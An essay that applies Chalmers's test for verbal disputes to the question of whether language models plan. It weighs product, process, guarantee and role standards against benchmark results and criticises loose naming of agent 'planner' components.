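The philosopher William James described an argument about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. The argument is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so choosing a meaning settles the argument.

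In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what a word in it means. Disputes can also be partly verbal. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, depending on what each pair already agrees on.

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word. The parties then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would settle at least part of the original argument. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word. For example, people arguing over whether someone is a murderer can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife, while people arguing over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree on everything else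 about Pluto. The test can fail for very basic words, such as "good", because there may be no other way to state the disagreement, but "plan" isn't that basic.

### Banning "plan"

Suppose a chatbot gives a couple a wedding checklist, and two of their friends disagree about whether it has planned the wedding. If they avoided the word "planned", both would say that the chatbot listed sensible tasks but didn't check whether the deposits clash, so their dispute is verbal. According to Cohnitz (2020) in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the usual view is that such a dispute should simply end.

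The argument among planning researchers is only partly about words. Some of it comes from the word "can". In their 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues use the heading "LLMs cannot generate executable plans in autonomous mode", but the results under it include Claude 3 Opus solving 356 of 600 Blocksworld problems. "Cannot" must therefore mean something like "cannot reliably". Corrêa and colleagues, who think models can plan, also say that models offer no guarantees. Both groups could agree that some models write working action sequences for some problems, and that someone should check those sequences.

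Several questions remain when nobody may say "plan":

- Does the model solve problems unlike any in its training data?
- When it works out consequences several moves ahead, do they affect its choice?
- Does it notice when no sequence of actions would reach the goal?
- How quickly does it get worse as problems grow?

The findings so far are mixed, but they don't contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the competition-style problems even when the names in them were replaced with random ones, though it recognised some of the domains. In four-in-a-row, the moves that models wrote down from further ahead in the game hardly affected which move they chose. Older models usually failed to recognise when a goal was impossible.

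At least one of these questions was part of the original argument. Kambhampati's group described o1-preview differently from earlier models because o1-preview succeeded on problems with random names. The group wouldn't have done so if it had been arguing only about a definition.

Sometimes a debate that avoids the word "planning" also needs to avoid its replacements, such as "reasoning". Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. OpenAI's Bubeck disagrees. They could test whether they disagree about more than the word "reasoning" by each predicting how a model's accuracy will change as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

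Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues applied this approach by replacing general claims about planning with properties that a program can check. They turned "tracking state and constraints" into the requirement that every action is possible when its turn comes, and "recognising infeasibility" into declaring a task unsolvable if and only if it has no valid plan.

Their replacement for "search and lookahead" leaves more out. The new criteria are more successes and no wasted actions. Each valid plan's score is the length of the shortest possible plan divided by the length of the model's plan, so a model that uses six actions where four would do gets about 0.67. But a model with a good recipe could score a perfect 1 without looking ahead, so someone who cares about lookahead would still have reason to disagree.

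### Four standards

Chalmers recommends asking what we want a thing to do for us instead of what it really is. People want at least four things from planning, and each sets a different standard for who or what counts as a planner.

Someone who needs a delivery route mostly cares about the *product*, a plan that works. This standard is easy to apply, and it applies equally to people and machines because it doesn't require looking inside either. But a card printed with the solution to one puzzle also meets it. Requiring success on new problems rules out the card, but the unstack-stack method for Blocksworld still passes, even though it never compares alternatives.

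The *process* standard requires simulating possible futures and comparing them. The best argument for it is that the process affects what happens in untested cases. A couple who chose a hall because they thought about rain can reconsider if the forecast changes, while a couple who copied their friends may not know that the weather mattered. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system, including when its answers are hard to check.

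Some conventional planners work by reordering a set of steps until no step undoes what another needs. They never simulate a future from start to finish, so a strict process standard would exclude them.

The process standard is also hard to apply, so people are tempted to rely on scores. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) says that recent models have closed much of the gap with planners. The models score lower on disguised problems, which shows only that familiar names help, as with the early Mystery Blocksworld results. The paper, however, takes the lower scores as confirmation that the progress comes from world knowledge "rather than symbolic search".

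A third standard is a *guarantee*, meaning that the planner must be sound and complete. This matters most before an irreversible step, such as paying a deposit, or when someone needs proof that a goal cannot be achieved. But no human meets this standard, and even the fast main search in the planner FF fails it.

Finally, a plan can have a *role* in guiding what its owner does later, as in Bratman's account of intention. The agents in Smallville, a simulated town that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes, may be the best case for applying this standard to language models. The program stores each agent's experiences and gives the important ones to a language model, which writes a detailed plan for the next day and can revise it. These plans would be only text if the agents ignored them. But guiding later behaviour does not seem to be enough for planning, since a washing machine's programme also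 controls everything the machine does next, and few people would say that the machine plans.

The table applies the standards to a chess program that searches before each move, a cake recipe that a cook knows by heart, a person packing for a trip, and a current reasoning model without tools.

| | Product: does it give plans that work? | Process: does it compare futures? | Guarantee: is it sound and complete? | Role: does the plan guide later action? |
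|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | It gives good moves, but the opponent can upset any fixed sequence | Yes | Not in ordinary play, because it stops searching at some depth | Hardly, if it searches again on every move |
| Memorised recipe | Yes, for one cake in a normal kitchen | No | No, since it covers only one cake | Yes, once the cook decides to bake |
| Person packing | Usually | Yes, if they think about what the trip may involve | No | Yes |
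| Reasoning model | Often, on formal problems | Uncertain | No | Within an answer, sometimes; over several days, only if something stores the plan |

The only clear difference between the packer and the cook is their process. Anyone who says that the packer plans and the cook doesn't must therefore rely on process, the aspect of reasoning models we know least about.

The four-in-a-row results count against the models here, but some evidence is more favourable. Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld as an abstract puzzle about rewriting a graph, so that the towers were no longer obvious, and interpreted Gemini 3's reasoning traces as evidence that it was simulating an algorithm. But traces can mislead, and a model can simulate an algorithm without comparing several possible futures.

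### Calling a component a planner

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who later disguised the names in planning problems, complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a program will do. McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he was mocking, according to Paine (2009), a blog post that shares the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. In advice quoted by Quanta Magazine, he said that a researcher who has called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034", then see whether they can convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding.

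His advice works well for the many agents that have a part called a planner. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) describes an agent called HELPER, whose PLANNER component receives an instruction and finds the most similar instructions in its memory. PLANNER gives these and their programs to a language model, which writes a new program from actions such as "goto", "pickup" and "slice".

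If the component had a meaningless name like G0034, a reader would probably say that it looks up examples and adapts them. The language model might also work out the result of each action, but someone would have to show that it does. The paper's name for the method, "Retrieval-Augmented LLM Planning", presents retrieval as an aid to planning, while Kambhampati treats retrieval as the alternative to planning.

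*Cogito, ergo sum* (2025), a paper about writing code with agents, says that an agent's planning component splits a task into subtasks, schedules them and adjusts to feedback. A researcher with a strict definition of planning could call the first job "decomposition" and the second "scheduling", and question whether the component plans at all.

More specific names can be useful because researchers can check whether they are accurate. Liu and colleagues describe the Modular Agentic Planner, which uses a language model for each of six parts, including a decomposer, a predictor and an evaluator. The name "predictor" is accurate if the situations that part predicts match what happens, and "evaluator" is accurate if that part rates better situations more highly. The system did well on the Tower of Hanoi and PlanBench, which is evidence that it works as a whole, but each part still needs to be tested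 separately.

Tree of Thoughts is a method that has a model propose and score partial answers. Kambhampati and colleagues say that it borrows the vocabulary of search but has little connection to search programs. They regard its "tree" as a way of producing varied prompts.

### The case for using the word loosely

None of this makes it wrong to call a checklist a plan. People used the word that way long before computers existed, and a couple who say they have a plan for their wedding rarely mislead anyone. No field has an exclusive claim to the word, either. Psychologists defined plans as loose, partly unfinished hierarchies in 1960, eleven years before STRIPS. If planning researchers can narrow an ordinary word for their own purposes, people who build agents can reasonably use it more broadly.

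Loose names can also help designers. Liu and colleagues argue for borrowing designs from cognitive science and older AI, partly because people can understand the resulting agents more easily. When an agent does things in a strange order, a new engineer can guess roughly where to look if one component is called "planner" rather than "G0034".

Quanta Magazine compares talk of AI reasoning to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because horsepower is a unit with a fixed definition that lets buyers compare cars. "Can plan" has no such definition, so two products described that way may have little in common.

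Chalmers also points out that some verbal questions matter in practice, as when a law or a contract depends on a word. If a couple pay a company to plan their wedding and receive only a checklist, whether they are entitled to a refund could depend on what "plan" meant in the contract.

### When one sense is taken as evidence for another

Using "planning" loosely causes the most trouble when someone shows that a system plans in one sense and then relies on another sense. *AI Wellbeing*, a philosophy paper, says that agents like those in Smallville turn the reasoning abilities of language models into "full-fledged planning agents". The agents write plans and act on them, which is good evidence of planning by role. But the language model behind them was a version of GPT-3.5, which solved none of the competition-style problems. A reader who took "full-fledged" to mean that the agents could handle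 conflicting subgoals would be wrong.

The opposite mistake is to treat failure at a strict task as evidence against planning in general. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) discusses tests of several models on three NP-hard optimisation problems, reworded so that they no longer resembled textbook versions. The models' accuracy fell quickly as the number of items grew. The paper takes this as evidence that language models have difficulty with general reasoning about the real world. But optimisation problems require the best possible answer, and few people could find it for a large NP-hard problem in their heads, even though they can pack for a trip.
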